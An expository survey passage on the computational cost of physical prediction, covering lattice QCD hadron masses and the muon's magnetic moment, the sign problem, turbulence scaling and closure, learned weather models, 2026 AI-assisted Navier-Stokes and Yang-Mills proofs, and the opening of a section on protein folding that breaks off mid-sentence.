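QCD predicts only ratios of masses, so at least one measured mass has to set the scale. The calculation needed three constants: the coupling, the mass of the strange quark, and one average mass for the up and down quarks. The group fixed these with the measured masses of the pion, the kaon and the Ξ (a heavier relative of the proton with two strange quarks), then predicted the other nine masses. They repeated the analysis with the Ω, which has three strange quarks, in place of the Ξ.

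They had to correct for three differences between the lattice and the real world. The grid has a finite spacing, so they used spacings of 0.125, 0.085 and 0.065 femtometres (a proton is about 1.7 across) and extrapolated to zero. The box is also finite, which causes an error that falls exponentially as the box gets larger. They kept the box at least about four times the natural length set by the pion's mass, and at one setting they tried several box sizes to check that this was enough. Finally, light quarks take more computing than heavy ones, so the group simulated quarks that were heavier than real ones. These gave pions of 190 MeV and above, and the group extrapolated down to the real pion's 135 MeV.

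Each extrapolation involves choices, such as which curve to fit and which points to leave out. The correct masses were already known, so the group guarded against favoring choices that reproduced them. For each particle, they ran all 432 combinations of reasonable choices and weighted the results by quality of fit. They took the median as the prediction and the spread as the systematic error.

| Particle | Measured mass (MeV) | Calculated mass (MeV) |
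|---|---|---|
| ρ | 775 | 775 ± 32 |
| K* | 894 | 906 ± 15 |
| Nucleon (proton or neutron) | 939 | 936 ± 33 |
| Λ | 1,116 | 1,114 ± 16 |
| Σ | 1,191 | 1,169 ± 23 |
| Δ | 1,232 | 1,248 ± 115 |
| Σ* | 1,385 | 1,427 ± 58 |
| Ξ* | 1,533 | 1,565 ± 30 |
| Ω | 1,672 | 1,676 ± 25 |

The 33 MeV error on the predicted nucleon mass combines 25 MeV from sampling and 22 MeV from the extrapolations, mostly the one in quark mass. The prediction differed from the measured value by 3 MeV, which is partly luck given the size of the error. When the group used the Ω mass to set the scale, the prediction was 953 MeV. The test was therefore precise to about 3.5% for the nucleon, and all nine predictions agreed with the measured masses to within roughly their stated errors. The calculation counts as first-principles in this field because the group fitted curves only to their own simulations and to the three input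 masses.

The simulations covered 14 combinations of spacing and quark mass, most of which had between 500 and 10,000 sampling runs. They ran on Blue Gene supercomputers in Germany and France and on two smaller clusters. The newer of the German machines had a peak speed of about 220 trillion operations per second. At that speed, it would have performed about 7 × 10²¹ floating-point operations (FLOP) in a year, but the group shared it with other users.

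### The Berlin Wall

Seven years earlier, such a calculation had looked out of reach. At the field's 2001 conference in Berlin, the largest groups presented estimates of the computing needed to repeat the best quenched results with the determinant included. Peardon's *Progress in lattice algorithms* gives the range as 10 to 100 Tflop-years. One Tflop-year is a trillion operations per second for a year, or 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The fastest supercomputer of the time sustained about 7 trillion operations per second, so it would have needed about 14 years to complete 100 Tflop-years.

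Simulations with realistic quark masses looked far harder. Physicists plotted the computation needed for 1,000 independent configurations against the ratio of the pion's mass to the ρ's, which is 0.17 in nature. Most simulations had a ratio of about 0.6 or somewhat less. In the formula from the Japanese groups CP-PACS and JLQCD, the computation grew as the inverse sixth power of this ratio, so going from 0.6 to 0.17 multiplied it by about 1,700. The curve rose so steeply that people named it the Berlin Wall. *Actions for dynamical fermion simulations* describes it as the point where simulations become "essentially un-feasible".

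The steepness came largely from the algorithm. The standard method moves a configuration along a fictitious path in many small steps, under forces derived from S. At each step, computing the force from the quarks requires solving a linear system with as many unknowns as the determinant has rows. Lighter quarks make this system harder to solve. They also make the force more erratic, which requires shorter steps.

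Several groups found ways to split the quark force into parts. One part is large but quick to compute, and another is small but slow to compute. The program can take short steps for the first and long steps for the second, so it computes the slow part much less often. *Algorithms for Dynamical Fermions* shows that this method makes much lighter quarks practical to simulate. In the newer formula in *Light dynamical fermions on the lattice*, the amount of computation rises roughly as the inverse of the quark mass instead of the inverse cube, which put pions of 250 to 300 MeV within reach. The pion's mass is proportional to the square root of the quark mass, so the step from 0.6 to 0.17 now multiplied the computation by about 12.

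The lower exponent alone therefore reduced the computation needed at realistic quark masses by a factor of about 140. Between late 2001 and mid-2008, the speed of the world's fastest supercomputer also rose about 140-fold, from 7 to 1,000 trillion operations per second. By this rough comparison, algorithms and hardware contributed equally, but it leaves out the computation that the new algorithms saved at heavier masses. *Lattice QCD* (2008) describes algorithms as the major factor, with new computers and better theory in an important supporting role. The plots are more useful for comparing the speed of algorithms than for estimating the total computation a realistic calculation needs, because they assumed a box about 1.9 femtometres wide. *The Rational Hybrid Monte Carlo Algorithm* calls this box far too small and coarse to represent real quark masses.

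Within a few years of the 2008 calculation, several groups were simulating at the physical quark masses and no longer had to extrapolate to them. The remaining obstacle is the lattice spacing, a. *Domain wall fermions* (2026) notes that the computing required still grows with a large power of 1/a. If the power is six, halving the spacing takes 64 times the computing. This growth is much slower than the exponential growth that limits exact calculations on molecules.

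### The muon's magnetism

Lattice QCD has since changed how physicists interpret one of the most precise measurements in physics, that of the muon's magnetism. The muon resembles the electron but is 207 times heavier. It behaves as a tiny magnet whose strength physicists express as a number g. Dirac's equation for the electron gives g = 2 exactly. Short-lived particles that appear and vanish around the muon raise this slightly, and the fractional excess, a = (g − 2)/2, depends on every kind of particle in nature, including any undiscovered ones. In most theories, undiscovered heavy particles would affect the muon about 43,000 times more than the electron.

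Most of the calculation is an expansion in a small parameter, the strength of electromagnetism, which is about 1/137. Quarks and gluons contribute only about 0.006% of the total, but at energies where QCD has no small parameter, and they account for nearly all of the uncertainty. Aliberti, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model*, break the prediction down as follows:

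| Source | Contribution to a (units of 10⁻¹¹) |
|---|---|
| Electromagnetism | 116,584,718.8 ± 0.2 |
| Weak force | 154.4 ± 0.4 |
| Quarks and gluons, vacuum polarisation | 7,045 ± 61 |
| Quarks and gluons, light-by-light scattering | 115.5 ± 9.9 |
| Total | 116,592,033 ± 62 |

In vacuum polarisation, a photon near the muon briefly turns into quarks and gluons. For decades theorists calculated the size of this effect from experimental data. The same process controls how often colliding electrons and positrons produce hadrons, so they took measurements of that rate at many energies and integrated them with a known formula. An experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory measured a value of a around 3.5 standard deviations above predictions of this kind (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2026, *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment*). On 7 April 2021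 a new experiment at Fermilab confirmed the Brookhaven value. The gap grew to 4.2 standard deviations, and many physicists hoped that it came from an unknown particle.

On the same day, the Budapest-Marseille-Wuppertal group published a lattice calculation of the main vacuum polarisation term. They found 7,075 ± 55 in the units of the table, whereas the collider data had given 6,931 ± 40. Using the lattice value in the prediction reduced the gap to about 1.5 standard deviations. But this was a single calculation that disagreed with several experiments, and it did not settle which value was correct.

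Two developments then favoured the lattice. Other groups calculated the same quantity in more than a dozen papers, and their results were consistent enough to average. The CMD-3 collider experiment in Novosibirsk also measured how often electrons and positrons produce pairs of pions. This is the most important part of the collider data, and the CMD-3 result disagreed with those of earlier experiments. A panel of experts questioned the CMD-3 team in detail and found no mistake. Aliberti and colleagues concluded that the collider results now conflict too much to average, and based their prediction on the lattice average, which has an error of about 0.9%.

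*Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2025) reports Fermilab's final value as 116,592,070.5 ± 14.8 in the same units, a precision of 127 parts per billion. The world average exceeds the new prediction by 38 ± 63, so the two agree within the uncertainty. The experimenters confirmed their earlier value with better precision each time, and the apparent sign of a new particle disappeared because the prediction changed. A smaller effect could still exist, since the prediction is about four times less precise than the measurement. Nobody has yet explained why the collider experiments disagree.

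### The sign problem

Lattice QCD needs positive weights because a program cannot sample configurations with negative or complex probabilities. The weights are positive for a single proton in empty space. The sign problem arises in matter with many more quarks than antiquarks, such as the core of a neutron star, where the determinant in the weights becomes complex.

A program can sample with the absolute values of the weights and put the signs, s, back when it averages:

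⟨O⟩ = ⟨O·s⟩′ / ⟨s⟩′,

where the prime marks an average over the samples. But positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, and the average sign shrinks as exp(−VΔf/T) for a volume V at temperature T, where Δf is the difference in free energy per unit volume between the real system and the one the program samples. To distinguish such a small number from zero takes about exp(2VΔf/T) samples. If one box needs a million samples, a box twice as large needs a million million.

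Matthias Troyer and Uwe-Jens Wiese proved in 2005 that a general solution to the sign problem almost certainly doesn't exist. They started from the spin glass, a grid of tiny magnets whose couplings conflict, so that no arrangement gives every pair its lowest energy. Finding the lowest energy of the whole grid is at least as hard as any problem in NP. They rewrote the spin glass as a quantum system in which the conflicting couplings show up as negative weights. Without the negative signs, the system is an ordinary magnet that is easy to simulate. A method that removed the sign problem from every such system in reasonable time would therefore solve every problem in NP.

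Like the hardness proofs for chemistry, this one concerns the worst case, so it doesn't rule out a special method for QCD. Physicists have solved the problem exactly for some simpler models by grouping contributions so that the negative ones cancel in advance. For hot matter with a small excess of quarks, they can expand around zero excess, where the weights are positive. This expansion doesn't extend to the conditions in a neutron star's core, so astrophysicists model the core with effective theories of nuclear matter, which they check against the measured masses and sizes of stars.

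### The Yang-Mills problem

Physicists calculated these masses without a proof that the continuous theory behind the lattice is mathematically consistent. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for such a proof for Yang-Mills theory, which here is QCD without quarks. The proof must show that the quantum theory exists in continuous four-dimensional space-time and that it has a mass gap, meaning that its lightest particle has a mass greater than zero. The mass gap is the spectral gap in the undecidability theorem of Cubitt and colleagues, but for one particular kind of theory instead of every possible material.

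OpenAI proved the first half in the autumn of 2026, after its work on another Millennium problem, about the Navier-Stokes equations of fluids. According to *Yang-Mills Exists* (4gravitons, 2026), the company took the proof to Gross, who assembled a committee of physicists to check it. The committee put the proof online on 10 November, according to *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* (Lausson, 2026). A computer can verify the logic of a formal proof, but people have to judge whether it proves the right theorem. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the first version of the formal theorem was slightly too weak to show that the theory was really Yang-Mills. They devised stronger tests, which the proof passed, and found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier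 work on which the construction rests. At the end of November, the mass gap was still open and the prize unclaimed.

A proof of the mass gap would not reduce the computing needed to find particle masses. Lattice calculations already put the lightest particle of pure Yang-Mills theory at around 1,700 MeV, whereas a proof could establish that the mass is above zero without giving its value. Pure Yang-Mills theory also lacks quarks, which take up most of the computing time in a realistic calculation. Even with a proof that the continuous theory exists, researchers would still have to run simulations at several lattice spacings to find out what it predicts. They now estimate the error at a given spacing by comparing their own runs. Mathematicians might eventually derive a strict limit on that error, which would make the error bars more trustworthy but would save computing only if the limit were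 tight enough to let researchers skip the finest lattices.

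## Turbulent flow from the equations of fluid motion

Lattice physicists can choose their grid spacing and extrapolate to zero. Anyone who simulates a turbulent fluid has less freedom, because the grid must be fine enough to capture the smallest eddies, and these shrink as the flow gets faster. The equations are much older than QCD. Claude-Louis Navier and George Gabriel Stokes worked them out in the first half of the nineteenth century. For a fluid that cannot be compressed, they are

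∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −(1/ρ)∇p + ν∇²u + f, with ∇·u = 0,

where u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure and ρ the density. The first equation is Newton's second law for a small parcel of fluid. Its left side is the parcel's acceleration. The velocity at a fixed point may change with time, which gives ∂u/∂t, and the parcel also moves to places where the flow is different, which gives (u·∇)u. On the right, pressure pushes the parcel from high to low, and the viscosity ν, a measure of internal friction, evens out differences in speed between neighbouring parcels. The last term, f, is any outside force, such as gravity or a propeller. The second equation states that as much fluid enters any small region as leaves it.

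Most of the difficulty comes from (u·∇)u, which multiplies the velocity by itself. Through this term, large swirls break up into smaller ones, while viscosity smooths them out. For a flow with typical speed U and size L, the first effect is of order U²/L and the second of order νU/L². Their ratio is the Reynolds number,

Re = UL/ν.

At a low Reynolds number (Re), friction keeps the flow smooth. According to *Beyond chaos* (Eyink and Goldenfeld, 2025), turbulence in a pipe can sustain itself above an Re of about 2,000, although careful experimenters have kept the flow smooth up to about 100,000. Water moving at one metre per second through a pipe one centimetre wide has an Re of 10,000. For the air around a car on a motorway, Re is about 10 million.

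### The cost of following every eddy

In a turbulent flow, energy enters the largest eddies, passes to smaller and smaller ones, and finally turns into heat. By 1935 the British physicist G. I. Taylor had concluded that each kilogram of fluid loses energy at a rate

ε ≈ U³/L.

Viscosity does not appear in this formula, even though viscosity turns the motion into heat. In a less viscous fluid, the energy passes down to smaller eddies before friction converts it to heat, but the rate of conversion hardly changes.

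The Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov worked out in 1941 how small the eddies get. He assumed that the size of the smallest, η, depends only on ε and ν. Only one combination of the two has the units of a length:

η = (ν³/ε)^(1/4).

Substituting Taylor's formula for ε gives

L/η ≈ (UL/ν)^(3/4) = Re^(3/4).

A direct simulation needs grid points about η apart, so it needs Re^(3/4) of them in each direction and Re^(9/4) in all. The fluid must not cross more than about one grid cell per time step, so following it for the time L/U that a large eddy takes to turn over requires another Re^(3/4) steps. The total work therefore grows as Re^(9/4) × Re^(3/4) = Re³. With all constants set to one, going from the pipe to the car gives these figures:

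| | Re = 10⁴ | Re = 10⁷ | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid points in each direction | 1,000 | 180,000 | 180 times |
| Grid points in all | 10⁹ | 5.6 × 10¹⁵ | 5.6 million times |
| Time steps | 1,000 | 180,000 | 180 times |
| Updates of a grid point | 10¹² | 10²¹ | 1 billion times |

If each update takes about 1,000 operations, the pipe needs 10¹⁵ FLOP, which a good graphics processor completes in minutes or less. The car needs 10²⁴ FLOP. The Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory performs about 10¹⁸ operations per second and would take 12 days at full speed. Real fluid codes run far slower than that because the processors spend much of their time exchanging data. Storing the velocity and pressure at every point would also require nearly 20 times Frontier's memory. For an aircraft in flight, the lecture slides *The great, unsolved problem of turbulence and the need for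 wind tunnels* put the number of variables at 10¹⁸.

Because the work grows as Re³, a computer a thousand times faster raises the Reynolds number within reach by only a factor of ten.

P. K. Yeung's group at Georgia Tech ran the largest direct simulation of incompressible turbulence, using a cube of fluid with 32,768 grid points along each side, or 35 trillion in all, as Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *The new frontier of fluid turbulence simulations* (2026) reports. *Experiences Readying Applications for Exascale* (2023), an earlier account of preparing the code, describes running a problem of this size on 4,096 nodes of the Frontier supercomputer. Even on Frontier, a long simulation at full resolution would have taken too much computing time, so the group ran a longer simulation on a coarser grid, refined the grid for short bursts, and averaged over the bursts.

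The Reynolds number quoted for this simulation, 2,500, sounds barely turbulent because Yeung bases it on the Taylor scale, a length between the largest and smallest eddies. Based on the largest eddies, it is a few hundred thousand, which is between the values for the pipe and the car. For that Re, the formula above gives roughly one to four trillion grid points, about a tenth of the number used. The formula leaves out constant factors, such as the extra points needed for the cube to hold several large eddies. It is a better guide to how the amount of computation grows than to how much any one simulation needs.

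Another Georgia Tech team used even more points, over 200 trillion, to model the exhaust of 33 rocket engines, according to insideHPC's *Frontier Exascale CFD Methodology Gets Gordon Bell Nomination* (2025). The two records are hard to compare because the exhaust is a compressible flow at ten times the speed of sound, where sudden jumps in pressure are a major difficulty.

### What Kolmogorov worked out without a computer

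Kolmogorov's 1941 theory also predicts how energy is shared among eddies of different sizes, using little more than an assumption and a check of units. He assumed that the details of how the flow was stirred do not affect eddies much smaller than L, and that viscosity does not affect eddies much larger than η. The energy of eddies between these two sizes can then depend only on the energy flow ε and the size of the eddy.

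Let E(k) be the energy per unit of wavenumber k, where a large k means a small eddy. Its units are m³/s², those of ε are m²/s³, and those of k are 1/m. The only combination that fits is

E(k) = C ε^(2/3) k^(−5/3),

where C is a constant that the argument cannot supply. Experiments give about 1.5. In 1962, Canadian oceanographers published measurements from a fast tidal channel that followed the −5/3 law over a wide range of sizes, and other researchers have since found it in wind tunnels, the atmosphere and simulations. The theory covers jets, rivers and winds alike, and it predates useful computers.

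In the 1940s, the Norwegian-American chemist Lars Onsager went further and asked what the flow must look like as viscosity goes to zero. For the flow to keep losing energy, it must become so rough that the velocity difference between two points a distance r apart shrinks only as about r^(1/3), instead of in proportion to r as in a smooth flow. His argument needed no assumptions about probability. Experimenters have since observed this roughness (Eyink, 2024, *Onsager's "Ideal Turbulence" Theory*).

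Kolmogorov's theory has a flaw that the Soviet physicist Lev Landau pointed out early on. It treats ε as the same everywhere, but in a real flow, dissipation is concentrated in small, intense patches, an unevenness called intermittency. The theory predicts that the average of the nth power of the velocity difference grows with distance as r^(n/3). This is nearly right for n = 2. For n = 6, where rare large differences dominate the average, the predicted exponent is 2, but the measured one is about 1.8. Over a thousandfold range of distances, this makes the average sixth power at the smallest distance about four times larger than predicted.

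Some theoretical models give accurate exponents, but they rely on extra assumptions about how eddies break up and do not derive the exponents from the Navier-Stokes equations. In simulations, Yeung's group confirmed that average dissipation is nearly independent of viscosity, as Taylor had inferred, and found that the corrections for intermittency are larger than commonly assumed. These corrections matter for rare events that people care about, such as extreme gusts and pockets of heavily polluted air.

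### The closure problem

Engineers usually want averages, such as the drag on a car, so a natural approach is to average the equations and solve for those directly. Osborne Reynolds tried this in 1895 by splitting the velocity into a mean and a fluctuation, u = U + u′, and averaging every term. The fluctuation averages to zero wherever it appears alone, but (u·∇)u contains products of velocities, and the average of a product of two fluctuations is generally not zero. For example, if outward-moving fluid tends to be slow and inward-moving fluid fast, momentum moves inward on average, even though each fluctuation averages to zero.

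The averaged equation therefore contains six new unknowns, the distinct averages ⟨u′ᵢu′ⱼ⟩, where i and j are directions in space. We can derive equations for them from the Navier-Stokes equations, but these contain averages of products of three fluctuations, the equations for those contain averages of products of four, and so on. There are always more unknowns than equations, so solving them requires adding a relation that does not come from the Navier-Stokes equations. This is called the closure problem.

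The usual workaround is to treat turbulence as extra viscosity. The k-ε model, one of the most widely used, sets this viscosity to 0.09k²/ε, where k is the energy of the fluctuations per kilogram and ε is the rate at which that energy turns into heat. It adds one equation for k and another for ε. The 0.09 and four other constants were fitted to simple flows, so results from such a model don't follow from first principles alone. They become unreliable where the flow differs from those simple cases, as when air separates from a wing or the back of a car.

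This approach works better for gases. A gas also has an effective viscosity that comes from averaging over small motions, but its molecules travel only a tiny distance between collisions compared with the size of the flow. Because the ratio of these two lengths is small, physicists can calculate the viscosity by expanding in it. Turbulent eddies come in every size from L down to η, so they provide no such small ratio. Some researchers instead look for recurring shapes, such as the long streaks near a wall, and try to describe the flow with a few of them. Jiménez (2025), in *Chaos, coherence and turbulence*, credits the study of these structures with revolutionising the understanding of turbulence, but concludes that they cannot yet describe most of it.

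Large-eddy simulation is a compromise that computes the larger eddies step by step and models the effect of those smaller than a grid cell. Modeling only the small eddies is safer because they vary less from one flow to another. The method saves less computation near a solid surface, where even the eddies that carry most of the momentum are tiny. Engineers often replace the simulation there with a wall model, typically a formula in which the mean speed rises with the logarithm of the distance from the surface.

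In 2012, Haecheon Choi and Parviz Moin estimated how the number of grid points needed to simulate flow along a flat plate grows with the Reynolds number, here based on the plate's length. The thin layer near the plate raises the exponent for direct simulation slightly above 9/4. The growth rate for averaged models in the last row comes from *The Turbulence Problem in Fluids Engineering and a log(Re) Solution* by Yang, Li and colleagues.

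| Method | What the computer follows | Growth | Increase from Re = 10⁶ to 10⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct simulation | Every eddy | Re^(37/14) | 85 million times |
| Large-eddy simulation down to the wall | Larger eddies, including those near the wall | Re^(13/7) | 370,000 times |
| Large-eddy simulation with a wall model | Larger eddies away from the wall | Re | 1,000 times |
| Averaged model | The mean flow only | log Re | 1.5 times |

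The methods whose computing time grows least with Re also rely most on fitted assumptions. Yang and colleagues argue that only growth like log Re would count as a real solution for engineers. They draw an analogy with computer science, where a factoring algorithm counts as fast if its running time grows as a power of the number of digits. Averaged models already meet that standard but aren't accurate enough. Yang and colleagues propose using machine learning to combine averaged models with detailed simulations at low Re, then extrapolating the improved accuracy to high Re. They tested this on flow over a row of smooth hills. It is hard to know how far to trust such an extrapolation without data at the higher Re.

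### Predicting one flow and predicting its averages

Taylor thought turbulence seemed so hard because people had studied individual eddies instead of the average effect of many. He compared this to studying a gas molecule by molecule. The comparison is apt because individual eddies are even less predictable than the usual account of chaos implies.

In an ordinary chaotic system, each tenfold gain in accuracy lengthens the forecast by the same amount, but in turbulence each gain adds less time than the last. An error confined to eddies of size r spreads to eddies twice as large in about the time those eddies take to turn over, which under Kolmogorov's scaling is proportional to r^(2/3). If the largest eddies take a time T, those half their size take 0.63T, those half as large again take 0.40T, and so on. An error that starts in infinitely small eddies therefore reaches the largest ones after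 about

T(1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + …) ≈ 2.7T.

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz made an argument of this kind in 1969. It implies that even nearly perfect measurements could not extend a forecast of individual eddies beyond a few turnover times. Eyink and Goldenfeld call such flows "super-chaotic", because neighbouring paths separate at a rate that grows without limit as Re rises. In the limit of infinite Re, an exactly known starting state can lead to a random outcome. Simulations support this, but nobody has yet observed it directly in a laboratory flow.

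Theorists can still predict averages, sometimes very precisely. Near the onset of turbulence in a pipe, turbulent patches drift through otherwise smooth flow. A patch can die out, or it can split and spread into the fluid around it. This behavior resembles directed percolation, a simple random model that statistical physicists had already studied in detail.

Eyink and Goldenfeld describe how Goldenfeld and others connected turbulence in pipe flow to directed percolation. In a direct simulation of a single turbulent patch, the turbulence generated a sideways mean flow that then suppressed it, like prey feeding a predator. The group used this result to write a simplified random theory of the cycle, which does not track individual eddies, and showed that it belongs to the same class as directed percolation. Experimenters working with fluid between two cylinders, one of them rotating, found that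 above the critical Reynolds number Re_c, the turbulent fraction grows as (Re − Re_c)^0.276, with an exponent characteristic of directed percolation.

### Learned weather models

Weather forecasting requires predicting one particular flow, but only for a limited time. Physical forecast models solve a version of the fluid equations that includes the Earth's rotation, heat and moisture. Their grids are far too coarse for direct simulation. The main global model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has grid points about 9 kilometres apart, while the smallest eddies in the air are around a millimetre across. The models use approximate formulas to represent clouds, turbulence and other processes between those sizes.

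Since 2022, neural networks trained on past weather have matched or beaten these models on most standard measures. Google DeepMind's GenCast, published in December 2024, was more accurate than ECMWF's physical ensemble (a set of forecasts with slightly different starting states) on 97% of 1,320 combinations of variable, height and forecast time. It produced a 15-day forecast in about eight minutes on a single specialised chip. ECMWF began running its own learned model alongside the physical one in February 2025 and reported gains of up to 20% on some measures, while using about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. The US weather agency NOAA put learned models into operation in December 2025. They include an ensemble that combines learned and physical forecasts, which did better in NOAA's tests than either kind alone.

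Much of what the networks learned came from physical models. Most of the networks train on ERA5, ECMWF's hourly reconstruction of global weather since 1940. Weather stations, balloons and satellites leave gaps, which ECMWF fills by running a physical model and repeatedly correcting it towards the observations. A learned forecast also usually starts from an estimate of current weather that a physical model helped to produce. The low computing time per forecast therefore excludes decades of measurement and a large amount of earlier simulation.

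Neural networks have done worst at forecasting weather events unlike those in their training data. Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this in 2025 by removing all tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5 from a network's training set. The network then forecast category 5 storms as weaker than they were. When they removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, it could still forecast them there because it had learned from storms elsewhere. In the same year, Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues found that ECMWF's physical model forecast record-breaking heat, cold and wind better than several leading learned models. This is fairly good evidence that the networks learned how weather behaves within the range of their data more than the equations, though the second comparison covers only the models available at the time.

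### The singularity proofs of 2026

Mathematicians still do not know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly always stays smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. Such a breakdown is called a singularity, or blowup. Jean Leray proved in 1934 that solutions exist in a generalised sense, but he could not rule out singularities. The Clay Mathematics Institute put the question on the same list of prize problems as Yang-Mills.

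The official problem can be settled either way. Two of its four statements are that solutions without an outside force always stay smooth, and the other two are that a breakdown can occur for some smooth starting state and smooth force. OpenAI proved the second pair in early September 2026. Its announcement of 8 September, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), describes a group of about 10,000 AI agents that reached the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model took 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* quotes an estimate of several million dollars for the computing.

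OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* constructs a flow that starts at rest. Any incompressible flow satisfies the equations if the force is defined as whatever is left over when the flow is put into them. The hard part is choosing a flow whose speed becomes infinite while this force stays smooth, so that the breakdown comes from the fluid's own motion.

The chosen flow is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches along its axis. If τ is the time left before the singularity, then up to constants

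radius ∝ τ^(1/2), height ∝ τ^(1/2−h), speed ∝ τ^(−1/2−h),

where h is a fixed number between 0 and 1/100. As τ goes to zero, the speed becomes infinite. The vortex's energy is proportional to the speed squared times the volume, or τ^(1/2−3h), which goes to zero, so no infinite supply of energy is needed. On its own, this vortex would need an infinite force in a ring around its core. The proof therefore adds rapidly oscillating pulses in the ring. They grow by taking energy from the surrounding flow and carry momentum in a way that cancels the infinite part of the force.

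Earlier human work made much of this possible. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a method of building singular flows in stages. The mathematician Terence Tao explains in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term* (2026) that each stage adds a smaller and faster oscillation, which makes the flow more singular but changes the force very little. The force Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa used was not smooth enough for the prize problem. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had extended the method, with heavy use of AI, to a smooth force in a fluid without viscosity. They made their result public about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement.

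On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster published a proof that a singularity can form with no outside force. They too used AI heavily and formalised the proof in Lean. According to Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge and Buckmaster first found a numerical approximate solution whose pattern repeats at ever smaller sizes, then used rigorous perturbation theory to show that an exact solution lies close by. The small parameter in the perturbation theory is the error of the approximate solution.

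Mathematicians still have work to do on both proofs. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Hansen, 2026) shows that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written one, so the computer check does not verify the written argument. Tao considers the overall strategy of the November proof clear but wants a properly written version. He thinks solving a famous problem matters mainly as a way to gain understanding.

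### Why the cost of prediction did not change

The proofs show that at least one carefully designed flow breaks down, but this does not change the number of grid points an engineer needs to compute the drag on a particular car to within a percent or so. That number depends on the range of eddy sizes in the car's wake. The simulation would still need Re^(9/4) points if mathematicians had instead proved that every flow stays smooth forever.

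The singularity also lies outside the conditions where the equations describe a real fluid. They assume that a fluid is continuous and incompressible. If we put the viscosity of water into OpenAI's formulas and leave out the constants, the vortex reaches the speed of sound when its core is less than a nanometre wide, or a few molecules across. Neither assumption holds at that speed and size. Freiberger (2026) writes in *Has AI cracked a $1m maths problem?* that the result does not affect how people use the equations in practice, including in weather forecasting.

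Extra thought also helps with the two problems in different ways. A proof needs to be found only once, and 10,000 agents could search for it in parallel by reading, writing and checking arguments. A direct simulation has to be run again for each new shape or speed, and even a cleverer researcher can't leave out the small eddies without some reason to think a model can replace them. But Re³ describes how much computation this one method needs. It isn't a proved minimum for predicting averages, and nobody has shown that an accurate averaged model is impossible. Such a model would save far more computing than either proof, and researchers may well find one by reasoning, as Kolmogorov found his scaling.

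### What would count as solving turbulence

Katepalli Sreenivasan, a co-author of the Frontier study, has asked for decades how anyone would recognise a solution to the turbulence problem. In 2025 he and Jörg Schumacher published an *Annual Reviews* article titled "What Is the Turbulence Problem, and When May We Regard It as Solved?" In 2026 mathematicians settled one version of the problem, whether smooth flows can break down. Yang and colleagues define the problem as predicting flows accurately with the computing power available to engineers, and that remains unsolved.

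*What is isotropic turbulence and why is it important?* (2024) discusses an earlier version of Sreenivasan's question. It argues that researchers would first have to agree on what the problem is, and perhaps accept that an approximate solution counts as solving it if it is accurate enough. Physicists already apply that standard to other systems with many strongly interacting parts, and chemists apply it whenever they accept an error of 1 kcal/mol.

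*Resource Letter TF-1* compares turbulence with two problems that physicists once considered unsolved. The first was the critical point, where the difference between a liquid and its vapour disappears. A new theory, the renormalisation group, explained why very different substances behave alike there. The second was the theory of ordinary liquids. It had no such breakthrough, but physicists gradually came to regard it as solved because computer simulations reproduced the most important measurements. Turbulence has universal scaling laws like those at the critical point, but the letter suggests that people may stop calling it unsolved, as they did with liquids, once they can compute enough of what they observe.

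## Protein folding from the forces between atoms

In 2020, biologists also argued over what counts as a solution, when a neural network called AlphaFold 2 began to predict the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as experiments measure them. The network did not calculate how the forces between atoms fold a protein. Other researchers had spent decades on that calculation and had by then made it work for some small proteins.

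A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. Biologists call each unit of the chain a residue. Most proteins have to fold into a particular shape, the native structure, before they can function in a cell.

The American biochemist Christian Anfinsen showed that a chain can fold into this shape without help. He mainly studied ribonuclease, an enzyme of 124 residues. Four bonds between sulphur atoms join eight of its residues in pairs, and eight residues can pair up in 7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 105 ways. In his Nobel lecture, *Principles that Govern the Folding of Protein Chains* (Anfinsen, 1973), he describes breaking all four bonds and letting them form again while a strong urea solution kept the chain unfolded. The resulting mixture had only about 1% of the enzyme's normal activity, roughly what random pairing would give. His group then removed the urea and added a little of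 a chemical that lets the bonds rearrange, and eventually the whole mixture turned into normal ribonuclease.

Anfinsen concluded that the native structure is the one with the lowest free energy in the protein's normal surroundings, so the sequence of residues determines the shape. (Free energy depends on the energy of the chain and the water around it, and on how many ways they can arrange themselves.) He knew of exceptions such as insulin, which cells make by cutting a piece out of a longer chain that has already folded. Finished insulin does not recover its shape once its bonds have been shuffled. *Folding proteins* (1993) mentions later experiments in which a protein's working shape may not have the lowest free energy.

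### Levinthal's count

In 1969 the American biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a protein cannot find its folded shape by trying every possible one. In the usual version of the argument, each of the 100 links in a chain of 101 residues can take three positions, which gives 3¹⁰⁰ or about 5 × 10⁴⁷ shapes. Zwanzig, Szabo and Bagchi calculate in *Levinthal's paradox* (1992) that a chain trying 10¹³ shapes a second would need about 10²⁷ years to try them all. Yet many small proteins fold within milliseconds.

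A random search takes so long because a half-correct shape is no more likely to last than a completely wrong one. Zwanzig and his co-authors worked out what happens if each wrong link costs a small amount of energy U. In their model the average time to reach the correct shape is about

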